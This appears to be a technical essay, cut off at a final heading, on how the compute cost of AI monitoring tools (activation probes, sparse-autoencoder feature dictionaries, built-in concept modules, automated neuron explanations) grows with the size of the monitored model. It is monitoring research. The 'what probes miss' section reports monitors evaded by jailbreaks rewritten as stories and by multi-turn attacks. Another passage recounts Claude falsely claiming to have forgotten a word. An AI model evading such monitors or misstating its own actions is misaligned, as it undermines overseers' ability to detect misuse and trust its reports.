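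A probe slows the model more when each piece of text is held until the probe has scored it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) describes a system that works this way. On four graphics processors with 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The loss in output stayed within 8% across all the loads tested. Adding a fifth processor just for the probe reduced the loss to 0.6%, but output per processor was then about 20% lower than with four processors and no probe.

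These delays needn't grow with the target. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) estimates the added delay per token as the number of activations the probe reads multiplied by the time to copy and score each one, a formula that doesn't directly include the target's size. A slow probe can still hold up many users' requests, because commercial servers process them together. Khatri's software can prevent this by running probes in the background, but they can then only report a problem, not stop the answer.

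Memory needn't be an obstacle either. Spanioli and David found that 1,000 detectors running at once left 99.8% of the server's space for conversations in progress. Developers also don't have to retrain a probe each time the serving set-up changes. The 768 probes in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) worked on prompts even when the batch size and numerical precision differed from those used in training.

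### The same probe on targets of different sizes

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how probe accuracy depends on the target model's size. Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe on 20 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. One was a linear probe on the last token at a single layer, and the other was Anthropic's design, which uses every layer and every token.

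Public test sets were too easy or too small to show a trend, so Wu and Wei built six of their own from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, a request for a printer that can produce convincing twenty-pound notes becomes harmless when the notes are stage money. They report error as the probability that a probe scores a harmful example below a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0.

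On a test of true and false statements, with a million labels, the error of Anthropic's design fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. The seven sizes fit a power law closely:

error = 0.15 × N⁻⁰·²²

Here N is the target's size in billions of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the error by 0.86, and in the other families the factor ranged from 0.76 to 0.93. Similar laws held for both kinds of probe and all six tasks, which included jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. The fit was looser for violations of content policies.

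In the earlier error formula, r measures how much harder a larger target is to inspect. For these tasks r is negative, meaning larger targets are easier to inspect, so a developer can keep the same accuracy without a more elaborate probe. Part of the improvement may come from the probe having more weights on a wider target, but the cube-root estimate of the compute needed to run the probe already includes that growth.

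For any one target model, more labels can't reduce the error below a certain floor. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the error levelled off near 0.056. At the rate the floor falls with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, halving that floor would take a target about 23 times larger.

Probes also need fewer labels on larger targets. To get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, the probe needed 8,200 labels on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 240 on the largest. Most of the compute for building a probe goes into running the target on the labelled examples. The largest model uses 144 times as much compute per example as the smallest but needs only a thirty-fourth as many examples, so the total rises only about fourfold. Over all seven sizes, the number of labels fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the target's size, so the total compute grew roughly as the square root.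 The compute for training the target normally grows faster than its size, so building the probe takes a smaller fraction of the training compute with each generation.

Developers can use these laws to plan, because laws fitted to the smaller models in a family predicted the error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

Better probes could also slow the growth of a cascade's compute. If a probe separates cases more cleanly on a larger target, it can pass a smaller share p to the language model behind it, which would offset some of that model's growth. Wu and Wei didn't measure p, which depends on the small fraction of harmless cases with the highest scores. An error averaged over all thresholds is a poor guide to those cases.

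A smaller comparison by McKenzie and colleagues fits the same pattern. On the same measure, their probe's error was 0.113 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.087 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.084 on Llama 3.3 70B. Between the two Llama models, each doubling of parameters multiplied the error by about 0.91 on average, which is within Wu and Wei's range.

However, with larger target models, the model's own accuracy at judging whether a conversation was high-stakes improved faster than the probe's. The probe was slightly more accurate than a prompted copy of its target at 8 billion parameters, but slightly less accurate at 70 billion. Larger models may use information that a probe on one layer doesn't capture. Prompting a second copy of the target also takes the most compute of the options, with an overhead of around 100%.

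For some kinds of information, a probe would gain almost nothing from a larger target model once the target was big enough. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests whether a probe can identify which item in a prompt belongs with the one being asked about. Accuracy was near chance on models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and between 0.65 and 0.71 on models with a billion or more.

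Wu and Wei's experiments keep the text fixed and change the model that processes it. This suits detecting misuse, where the danger lies in what a user asks for. It is weaker evidence about detecting a target model's own misconduct, which could become subtler as models become more capable. Wu and Wei also used base models, which haven't been trained to act as assistants, and leading commercial models are probably much larger than 72 billion parameters.

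### What probes miss

The Gemini probes were still unreliable on some unfamiliar inputs after the problem of long prompts was solved. The chosen probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. McKenzie and colleagues found that single words could cause their probe to make mistakes. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not when they removed the word "emergency". Adding as few as 32 examples from the probe's intended setting improved it noticeably, so some of these failures come from the training data.

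The false alarm rate can also change in a new setting. In one test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced a rate of 18.7%. In a cascade, an increase like this raises p, and therefore the compute needed to run it, even though neither stage has changed.

Determined attackers are harder to catch. Kramár and colleagues found that their chosen probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. When a language model rewrote each attack as a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. A probe that beats a language model on a fixed set of attacks can therefore do worse than it on new ones. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used prompts from attackers who didn't know about the probes, and Wu and Wei's jailbreaks came from fixed templates, so neither study measures how much a larger target helps against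 someone who adapts to the defence.

Finally, developers have to decide in advance what each probe should detect. McKenzie and colleagues warn that this takes considerable work and leaves blind spots wherever someone overlooks a risk. A thousand linear probes would add only 0.016% to the invented target's compute, but it is harder to choose what they should detect and collect labelled examples of each. The list may well grow as models become more capable.

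## Feature dictionaries: how their size depends on the model

A feature dictionary, unlike a probe, doesn't require developers to choose in advance what to detect. It learns its latents without labels, and people then work out what each latent means. The drawback is size, because limited evidence suggests that the number of latents must grow about as fast as the target's parameter count, or faster, for the dictionary to describe the activations equally well. But developers have mostly released dictionaries of the same size for small and large targets.

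### Training a sparse autoencoder

Developers run the target on ordinary text and save its activation at a chosen layer for every token. The autoencoder then learns to rebuild each activation from the k latents that match it best. Each latent has a direction, a list of numbers as long as the activation, and the decoder adds up the directions of those k latents, each multiplied by a score for how well it matched. In symbols, for the design that Gao and colleagues used:

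z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

reconstruction error = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and z holds the scores, with all but the k highest set to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices W and the offset b to reduce the error. If only 32 of millions of latents can describe each token, the autoencoder does best when each latent stands for something that recurs in text, which is why people can often recognise what it tracks.

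Gao and colleagues report the error relative to always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. With unlimited latents and k = 1, a dictionary could have zero error and still be useless, because it could give every possible activation its own latent. So they also checked whether latents matched known concepts in 61 classification tasks, whether simple explanations predicted when a latent was active, and whether removing a latent affected only a few output tokens. Larger dictionaries generally did better on these tests too.

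### Listing everything instead of detecting one thing

A dictionary can reveal concepts related to dishonesty that a team building probes might never have thought to collect examples of, such as inner conflict. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. When they asked Claude to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, although its architecture makes this impossible. One of the latents active just before the reply was for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they forced this latent to twice its usual maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget.

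Templeton and colleagues say a dictionary only needs to be trained once. After that, finding a relevant latent usually takes only one or a few prompts, while a probe may need a new dataset for each concept. They also made probes from the few prompts they had used to find latents. They couldn't interpret any of these probes, and most failed to change Claude's behaviour in the expected way. This comparison favours dictionaries, because developers normally train probes on far more examples.

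Rare concepts are the last to get their own latents as a dictionary grows. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. A concept was more likely than not to have its own latent if it made up at least roughly one in n tokens of the training text, where n is the number of working latents. In the dictionary with 34 million latents, only about 12 million worked, because the rest had stopped activating during training. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

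Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. A concept without its own latent may still be represented by a combination of others. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. But a safety team searching the dictionary for a rare kind of misbehaviour would have to know which combination to look for.

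### OpenAI's scaling laws

Gao and colleagues measured how the error falls as a dictionary grows. They trained dictionaries of many sizes on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and fitted this formula:

L(n, k) = exp(α + βₖ ln k + βₙ ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

L is the error once training has converged, n is the total number of latents and k is the number active for each token. The fitted values are α = −0.50, βₖ = 0.26, βₙ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085.

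For a fixed k, this reduces to a power law plus a constant. At k = 32, ln k is 3.47, so the power of n is −0.017 − 0.042 × 3.47 = −0.163. The number in front is exp(−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.47) = 1.49, and the last term is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.47) = 0.199. That gives:

L = 1.49 × n⁻⁰·¹⁶³ + 0.199

The constant 0.199 is the error floor. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that this type of dictionary can't capture. Only the first term falls as the dictionary grows, and halving it takes about 71 times as many latents. The table applies the formula to several sizes and lists the compute needed to run each encoder on the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter target.

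| Latents (k = 32) | Reducible error | Total error | Encoder's compute relative to the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 2% |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.6 times |
| 1.1 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 180 times |
| 81 billion | 0.025 | 0.22 | 13,000 times |

Gao and colleagues didn't have enough compute to train their 16-million-latent dictionary to convergence, so they fitted the formula to smaller dictionaries. The last three rows are extrapolations.

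Training compute rises even faster than running compute, because larger dictionaries also need more data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew as n⁰·⁶⁵, where n is the number of latents, so training compute grew as n¹·⁶⁵. Halving the reducible error would take about 1,100 times as much training compute. Gao and colleagues point out that the data can't keep growing this slowly, because each latent would eventually have almost no data to learn from. If the data grew in proportion to the number of latents, the factor would be about 5,000.

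Letting more latents be active at once reduces the error. With 128 active (k = 128), the same formula gives an error floor of 0.177, and halving the reducible error takes only 23 times as many latents. But descriptions with more active latents are harder to read, and simple explanations based on token patterns became less accurate as k rose.

Gao and colleagues tested how much of GPT-4's ability their largest dictionary preserved by replacing the real activations at that layer with the rebuilt ones and running the remaining layers on them. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage with that caused by setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer the compute measure because zeroing a layer harms a model so badly that even a poor dictionary looks good by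 comparison. Losing the equivalent of 90% of the training compute is particularly relevant to safety because the abilities that distinguish a new model from its predecessors may depend on what the dictionary leaves out.

### Larger targets need more latents

Gao and colleagues then trained dictionaries on a series of increasingly large models with GPT-4's architecture and training set-up. At k = 32, dictionaries for larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. The scaling exponent was also worse for larger models, meaning that adding latents reduced the error more slowly.

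The error falls slowly as latents are added, so offsetting even a small increase in difficulty takes many more latents. With the exponent of 0.163, if a larger target raised the reducible error by 10%, the dictionary would need about 80% more latents to bring it back down.

The overhead of running a dictionary stays constant only if the number of latents grows as the two-thirds power of the target's parameter count. This is because the encoder's compute is proportional to the number of latents times the target's width, and width grows as the cube root of the parameter count. A target ten times larger could therefore have 4.6 times as many latents at the same overhead. If it needs more latents than that, the scaling exponent b is above 1.

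One experiment gives a rough idea of the dictionary size needed. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, all with k = 32, on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. The dictionary for the 1.7-billion-parameter model explained 79.6% of the variation in activations, but the one for the 8-billion-parameter model explained only 74.3%.

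They didn't test how many more latents would close this gap of 5.3 percentage points, but they did vary dictionary size on Llama 3.1 8B, where going from 32,000 to 128,000 latents raised the explained share by 3.9 points. If Qwen3-8B responded similarly, even four times as many latents wouldn't close the gap for a target 4.7 times larger. The dictionary could grow by a factor of only 2.8 if the overhead were to stay constant.

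This suggests that b is above 1 for a dictionary held to a fixed reconstruction error, but the estimate combines two model families. The explained share also varies by layer, from 68.1% to 71.3% across three layers of the same Llama model. A difference that large could account for more than half of the gap between the Qwen models.

A dictionary of fixed size therefore seems to be less complete for larger models, whereas Wu and Wei's probes were more accurate on them. Both results could arise because larger models represent more concepts, which makes the full list longer, and represent each one more clearly, which makes a single concept easier to find.

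### The compute for a complete dictionary

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, although they had no estimate of the total. They expected that finding all the features in every layer would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They concluded that the field had to find much more efficient algorithms.

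Training the invented target took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. A dictionary with a billion latents would have 62.5 times as many as the 16-million-latent one in the earlier example. If its training data also grew 62.5 times, to 2.5 trillion tokens, the encoder's forward pass alone would take about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, roughly nine times the target's training compute. If the data needed grew only as n⁰·⁶⁵, that pass would still take about twice the target's training compute. Both figures are for just one of the dozens of layers in a large model.

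The ratio of dictionary compute to the target's training compute could rise for larger targets. Suppose that a model learns a concept after encountering it a fixed number of times, and that developers increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. A target with ten times as many of both takes 100 times as much compute to train and learns concepts that are ten times rarer. Its dictionary then needs ten times as many latents and about ten times as much data. The target's width and number of layers also each grow by a factor of about 2.15, so dictionaries for every layer would take 10 × 10 × 2.15 × 2.15, or about 460, times as much compute. This corresponds to b = 4/3 and a 4.6-fold rise in the ratio.

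Nobody has shown that the assumption about learning holds, and better methods could change the result. Gao et al. and Templeton et al. both suggest a mixture of experts, which would reduce the encoder's compute by running only the part of the dictionary likely to matter for each token. Templeton et al. also hope that information about how activations affect the model's output could help a dictionary learn rare features from less data.

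A more basic objection is that a complete list may not exist. As Anthropic's dictionaries grew, one latent for San Francisco became two and then eleven, each more specific. Other latents, including a group for earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) likewise sorts the latents of larger dictionaries into new ones and ones that resemble latents in smaller dictionaries. It concludes that simply training larger dictionaries is unlikely to produce one standard list, and that the choice of size is subjective. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers whether some additional latents only divide up a single curved feature.

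If so, the compute needed to find "all the features" has no definite value, and a developer has to choose a standard, such as a given reconstruction error or a minimum concept frequency. For example, a team that only wants latents for concepts occurring at least once in a million tokens could keep its dictionary at roughly a million working latents, however large the target model became.

### What released dictionaries cost

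Google DeepMind has released the most extensive public collections of feature dictionaries. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the original collection, which covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Its successor covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
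|---|---|---|
| Largest target with every layer covered | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
| Latents per single-layer dictionary | 16,000 to 1 million | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Dictionary parameters trained | hundreds of billions | more than 1 trillion |
| Data stored | about 20 pebibytes (23 petabytes) | about 110 petabytes |
| Reported compute | more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute | none |

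Training the original Gemma Scope took at least 6 × 10²² FLOPs, about a fifth of the roughly 3.1 × 10²³ used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Google trained the two models that Gemma Scope inspects, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, on about 2 trillion and 8 trillion tokens respectively. By the 6ND rule (training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens), training the dictionaries took roughly 14% as much compute as training those two models.

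Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement of the newer collection, reports storage and parameters but not FLOPs. If each dictionary in the collection was trained on 8 billion tokens, as most in the original release were, the same rule gives about 5 × 10²² FLOPs for the collection's trillion parameters. That is about 2% of the compute used to train the largest Gemma 3 model, which Google trained on 14 trillion tokens. The estimate excludes the compute for producing the activations.

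The apparent fall from 14% to 2% is weak evidence of what larger targets need. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists the same single-layer dictionary sizes for the 270-million-parameter model as for the 27-billion-parameter one, which is 100 times larger. Other collections also use fixed sizes, including the dictionaries for Qwen3 models that Hanna and colleagues released in 2025, which all have 163,840 latents according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). A fixed size makes releases easier to produce and compare, but if Gao and colleagues are right, it also means that the dictionaries describe the larger models less completely.

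Some users even have a reason to choose smaller dictionaries for larger models. Dictionaries are commonly used to trace how latents in successive layers combine to produce an answer. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the team that made the collection, warns that this can take a great deal of compute, especially on bigger models, and suggests that users may want 16,000 latents per layer instead of 262,000.

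Capturing concepts spread across several layers takes even more compute. Single-layer dictionaries can miss these concepts, so the collection also includes dictionaries that cover several layers at once. In a straightforward implementation, their compute grows with the square of the number of layers, because latents in each layer help reconstruct the activity of every later one. McDougall and colleagues reduced this to roughly linear growth with software that skips inactive latents. The number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers, though, and they trained dictionaries across all layers only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

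Much of the practical difficulty is storage. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes to store the activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model. Keeping those activations for 10 to 100 days was still usually at least ten times cheaper than running the model again to regenerate them. Storing them also let the team retrain dictionaries with different settings.

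Developers may be able to store far fewer activations. Koriagin and colleagues reused a smaller set many times during training and cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with almost no loss in quality, although larger dictionaries needed larger sets. The same reduction would shrink the 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2 to between 2 and 14. The number of training steps stays the same, so reuse mainly saves storage and the compute for generating activations.

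Smaller groups can also train useful dictionaries. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained its own set for Llama 3.1 8B on 10 billion tokens of text, using 32 graphics processors. The Gemma Scope team has made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it hopes its collection will still help other researchers. Its technical paper notes that comprehensive sets of dictionaries still require a lot of compute compared with probes.

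### Building the concepts into the model

Developers could avoid much of this work by training the target to use a known list of concepts from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs built this way. An extra component, the concept module, sits between the model's main layers and the final layer that scores possible output tokens. It represents the text as a sum of contributions from known concepts, plus a remainder for everything the list doesn't cover. Because the final layer only multiplies and adds, each output token's score is exactly the sum of a separate part from each concept and one from the remainder. A developer can strengthen or weaken a concept by changing its contribution.

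No existing dataset had enough labels for this. Guide Labs extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts and trained an annotator to recognise them. The annotator then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text. If an annotator with A parameters processes each training token once, it adds a fraction A/(3N) to the compute for training a target with N parameters. An annotator with 1 billion parameters would add about 4% for Steerling-8B, and a smaller share for a larger target.

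To find out whether the concept module weakens the model, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it across a thousandfold range of compute. They tested both ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, and diffusion models like Steerling, which can fill in several tokens at once. For each type, the module shifted the exponents for compute-optimal training by a small, fixed amount. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the penalty for interpretability doesn't grow with scale. But even a small change in an exponent has a larger effect as compute increases, so developers of much larger models would need to check whether the conclusion still holds.

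The models also became easier to interpret as they grew. They recognised concepts more accurately, and more of each prediction passed through the known concepts instead of the remainder. In contrast, a separate dictionary of fixed size explains less of a larger model. However, Steerling's measures concern concepts that the developers chose and trained the model to use, while a dictionary's reconstruction error covers everything in the activations.

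The module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues project that it would fall below 1% in the largest current models. If the list of concepts stays the same length, the module grows only with the model's width. Its share is then inversely proportional to the two-thirds power of the model's parameter count and would reach 1% at about 64 billion parameters, which supports the projection. If the list had to grow in proportion to the parameter count, the module's share would rise instead.

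Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens before fine-tuning it as an assistant. By the 6ND rule, this training took about 6.5 × 10²² FLOPs, close to the minimum for the original Gemma Scope dictionaries alone. The model's average score on standard tests was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differ from Steerling in their data and training methods, so the paired runs with and without the module are better evidence of its effect.

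A developer can't add this kind of interpretability to a finished model without training the model further, whereas a dictionary works on any model whose activations are available. The list has 33,000 concepts, far fewer than the 16 million latents OpenAI trained for GPT-4. Anything not on the list goes into the remainder, and a developer looking for an unexpected kind of misbehaviour would still need another tool to search the remainder.

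## When a failure on larger models comes from the tool's budget

A dictionary with 32,000 latents describes a small language model better than a large one. This doesn't show that dictionaries fail on large models, because the dictionary stayed the same size while the model grew. The same caution applies to any safety tool. If a researcher tests a tool unchanged on larger and larger models and its accuracy falls, the method may not scale, or the larger models may need a larger tool.

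### Two explanations that look the same

Both explanations fit into a version of the earlier error formula:

error = F(N) + (Nᵃ ÷ T)ᶜ

N is the target's parameter count, and T is the tool's budget, in units chosen so that no other constants are needed. F(N) is the error floor, which may now depend on N. The exponent c measures how quickly the rest of the error falls as the budget grows. Like r ÷ s before, a measures how fast the budget must grow to keep up with N.

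The target's running compute is roughly proportional to N, so the scaling exponent b equals a for a tool's running compute. Training compute grows roughly as N² when developers increase parameters and data together, so b is about half of a for the compute needed to build a tool.

The table applies the formula to two invented cases with c = 0.25 and an initial budget of 10,000. In the flat-floor case, F stays at 5% and a is 1. In the rising-floor case, a is 0, but F rises from 5% to 13% and then 27%.

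| Target's size | Fixed tool, either case | Growing tool, flat floor | Growing tool, rising floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 10 | 23% | 15% | 18% |
| 100 | 37% | 15% | 30% |

With a fixed tool, the two cases give identical errors, so repeating that experiment more carefully can't separate them. Increasing the tool's budget in proportion to the target's size does separate them. The larger budget also reduces error somewhat when the floor rises, from 37% to 30% on the largest target, so an improvement with a bigger tool doesn't prove that the budget was the whole problem.

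The floor can also fall as targets grow, as it did for Wu and Wei's probes. T combines the tool's size, training data, training compute and compute per use, so a tool may have plenty of three of these and far too little of the other.

### Latents that never activate

A dictionary can have far fewer useful latents than its nominal size suggests. During training, some latents stop activating because other latents match every token better. They then receive no training signal and never recover. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. Almost two-thirds of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary were dead, so the same share of the encoder's compute contributed nothing.

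When Gao and colleagues took no countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died and reconstruction error was substantially worse. To prevent this, they started each latent's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction, so that it initially responded to the pattern it would help rebuild. They also added a training objective that uses dead latents to rebuild what the working ones missed, which gives the dead latents a training signal again. In their 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, only 7% of latents were dead.

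If 90% of its latents had been dead, a dictionary of 16 million latents would have had 1.6 million working ones instead of nearly 15 million. According to the scaling law for GPT-4 with 32 active latents, this would raise the reducible part of the error by about 44%.

Dead latents can even make error appear to have reached a floor, because their share tends to rise as dictionaries grow. Suppose a team makes its dictionary ten times larger, but the share of working latents falls from 90% to 10%. The larger dictionary has only about 11% more working latents, so its error would hardly change, and the team might conclude that larger dictionaries had stopped helping.

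### Larger dictionaries need more training

Even working latents need enough training. Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries of four sizes on Llama 3.1 8B for three lengths of time. The table gives the largest share of the variation in activations that each explained.

| Training tokens | 16,000 latents | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 63.9% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
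| 640 million | 65.2% | 68.0% | 70.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.28 billion | 65.3% | 68.1% | 70.3% | 72.0% |

Doubling the dictionary size from around 32,000 latents adds just 0.4 points in the first row, but 2.2 points with ten times as much training. Someone who saw only the first row could therefore conclude that dictionaries stop improving at around 32,000 latents. The largest dictionary was still improving at the end, from 71.1% to 72.0%, while the smallest had almost stopped. Koriagin and colleagues think the 71.1% reflected incomplete training, not the limit for a dictionary of that size.

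Larger dictionaries also needed more distinct data. In the longest training runs, the four sizes came within half a point of their best results with about 20, 40, 80 and 160 million distinct activations, so the requirement doubled with each doubling of latents. Rare concepts offer a simple explanation. If a concept appears in one activation in 10 million, a random sample of 20 million misses it completely about 14% of the time, whereas a sample of 160 million almost never does. Repeating the smaller sample gives the dictionary more practice on the concepts in it but can't add the missing one. (Activations from the same text are related, so real samples don't follow this arithmetic exactly.)

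A comparison that enlarges the dictionary but keeps the data fixed both increases the number of latents and reduces the data for each one.

### The gap between small and large Qwen3 models

The Qwen3 results from the same study (79.6% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 74.3% for the 8-billion one) used a fixed tool. When Koriagin and colleagues varied the number of distinct activations, the results levelled off for every model, so a shortage of distinct data didn't cause the gap between the two Qwen3 models. Longer training probably wouldn't have helped much either. On Llama, going from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens raised the result for a dictionary of this size by less than 0.1 points.

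That leaves the number of latents, the number active at once, and a higher floor. Koriagin and colleagues didn't vary any of these on Qwen3, and each result comes from a single training run, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference a larger dictionary would remove.

The Llama results allow a rough guess. Koriagin and colleagues fitted a scaling law to them and estimated that unlimited latents and data would explain 76.0% of the variation, 7.9 points more than the 32,000-latent dictionary did. If the Qwen3-8B dictionary is also 7.9 points below its ceiling, that ceiling is 82.2%. If the ceiling is the same for Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller model's dictionary was 2.6 points below it. The reducible error would then have roughly tripled, from 2.6 to 7.9 points, for a model 4.7 times larger.

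On Llama, the part of the error due to dictionary size fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of latents. Undoing a threefold rise would take about ten times as many latents, so a would be about 1.5. Keeping the overhead constant would allow only 2.8 times as many. So the dictionary has to grow faster than the model even if budget explains the whole gap, and if budget explains only part of it, adding latents won't close the rest. The borrowed ceiling could easily be wrong for Qwen3, but neither possibility suggests that a complete description of a larger model will take little compute.

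The limit also depends on the tool's settings. A 32,000-latent dictionary with a different design, which let about 100 latents be active at once, explained 76.3% of the variation on Llama, slightly above the limit fitted for 32 active latents. An apparent limit may therefore disappear when researchers change a setting they had treated as fixed.

### More budget can help by one measure and hurt by another

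Raising the number of active latents can make rare latents less reliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a latent that is active on a sentence stays active when someone paraphrases it. A safety team searching for a latent related to deception would want this reliability. As the researchers enlarged dictionaries for GPT-2 in the usual way, increasing both the total number of latents and the number active at once, the reliability of rare latents fell from 65.0% to 58.5%.

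At that point, many people would blame the size of the dictionary. Huang and colleagues instead varied the total and active numbers separately, training three dictionaries for each of nine combinations:

| What they changed | Range | Reliability of rare latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active at once | 32, 64, 128 | 64.5%, 59.1%, 49.7% |
| Latents in total | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 57.5%, 58.9%, 57.0% |

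Nearly all of the loss in reliability came from increasing the number of latents active at once. When more can be active, more sit close to the cutoff, where a small change in wording can push them out. Over the same range, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 for the largest dictionaries. A new training objective that kept latents above their close competitors raised reliability by 8.8 points on new texts, without a larger dictionary.

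The measure also determines whether a tool seems to have had enough training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million activations with ones trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the full-data result at 5 million and generally very close by 25 million. They then looked for the same latents in both dictionaries, counting a match only if both the encoder weights and the decoder directions were closely aligned.

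For one common design on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents matched at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. A team could reasonably stop early if it only needs to rebuild activations, but not if it wants to rely on particular latents.

Some of the remaining 71% may never match. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which dictionaries trained on identical data from different random starting points learned substantially different latents. Finding out how much additional data could help would require comparing two full-data dictionaries with each other and treating their agreement as the ceiling.

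### Explaining neurons with stronger models

Researchers faced a version of this problem before sparse autoencoders became common. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. A neuron is a single number inside one of the model's layers. GPT-4 first read passages on which a neuron was strongly active and wrote a short explanation, such as "words related to time". Another copy of GPT-4 used only the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. Each explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

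Most scores were low, and just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. In their summary of the scaling results in *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write that scores fell sharply as the inspected model grew and improved only slowly as the explaining model grew, which on its face is a very poor scaling result.

Some evidence suggested that the explainer's budget mattered. OpenAI, which published the work, reported that scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanations after checking them. People also wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, so GPT-4's explanations weren't the best possible.

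But the largest improvement came from changing what GPT-4 had to explain. Bills and colleagues searched for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that had simple explanations. In one layer, the average score was 0.147 for single neurons and 0.718 for these directions. The comparison overstates the directions' advantage, because the search selected them for high scores. Still, it suggests that much of the problem lay in the neurons. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things has no accurate short explanation, so even a more capable explainer can't find one.

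*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) supports this reading. It found high error rates even in GPT-4's most confident explanations, and little or no evidence that the neurons influenced the model's behaviour as the explanations implied. It also questions whether neurons are the right thing to explain, a concern that sparse autoencoders partly addressed.

The compute needed for explanations has also fallen greatly. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million latents for GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. This 24- to 150-fold reduction lowers the starting cost, but it doesn't show how fast the compute needed grows with model size. If developers increase a model's depth and width together, the number of neurons grows as the two-thirds power of the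 parameter count. Explaining every neuron with the same explainer would therefore take a smaller share of the target's compute as the target grows, provided that individual neurons don't become harder to explain.

A fixed limit on a tool can make a larger model seem harder to explain than it is. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) restricted explanations to ten words. This barely affected prediction scores on Pythia-160M, a very small model, but lowered them on Apertus-8B, which is about 50 times larger. Anyone who had used only the ten-word limit would have overestimated how much harder the larger model was to explain. The two models differ in more than size, so the experiment doesn't establish how long explanations need to be for models of other sizes.

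### When extra latents don't find new concepts

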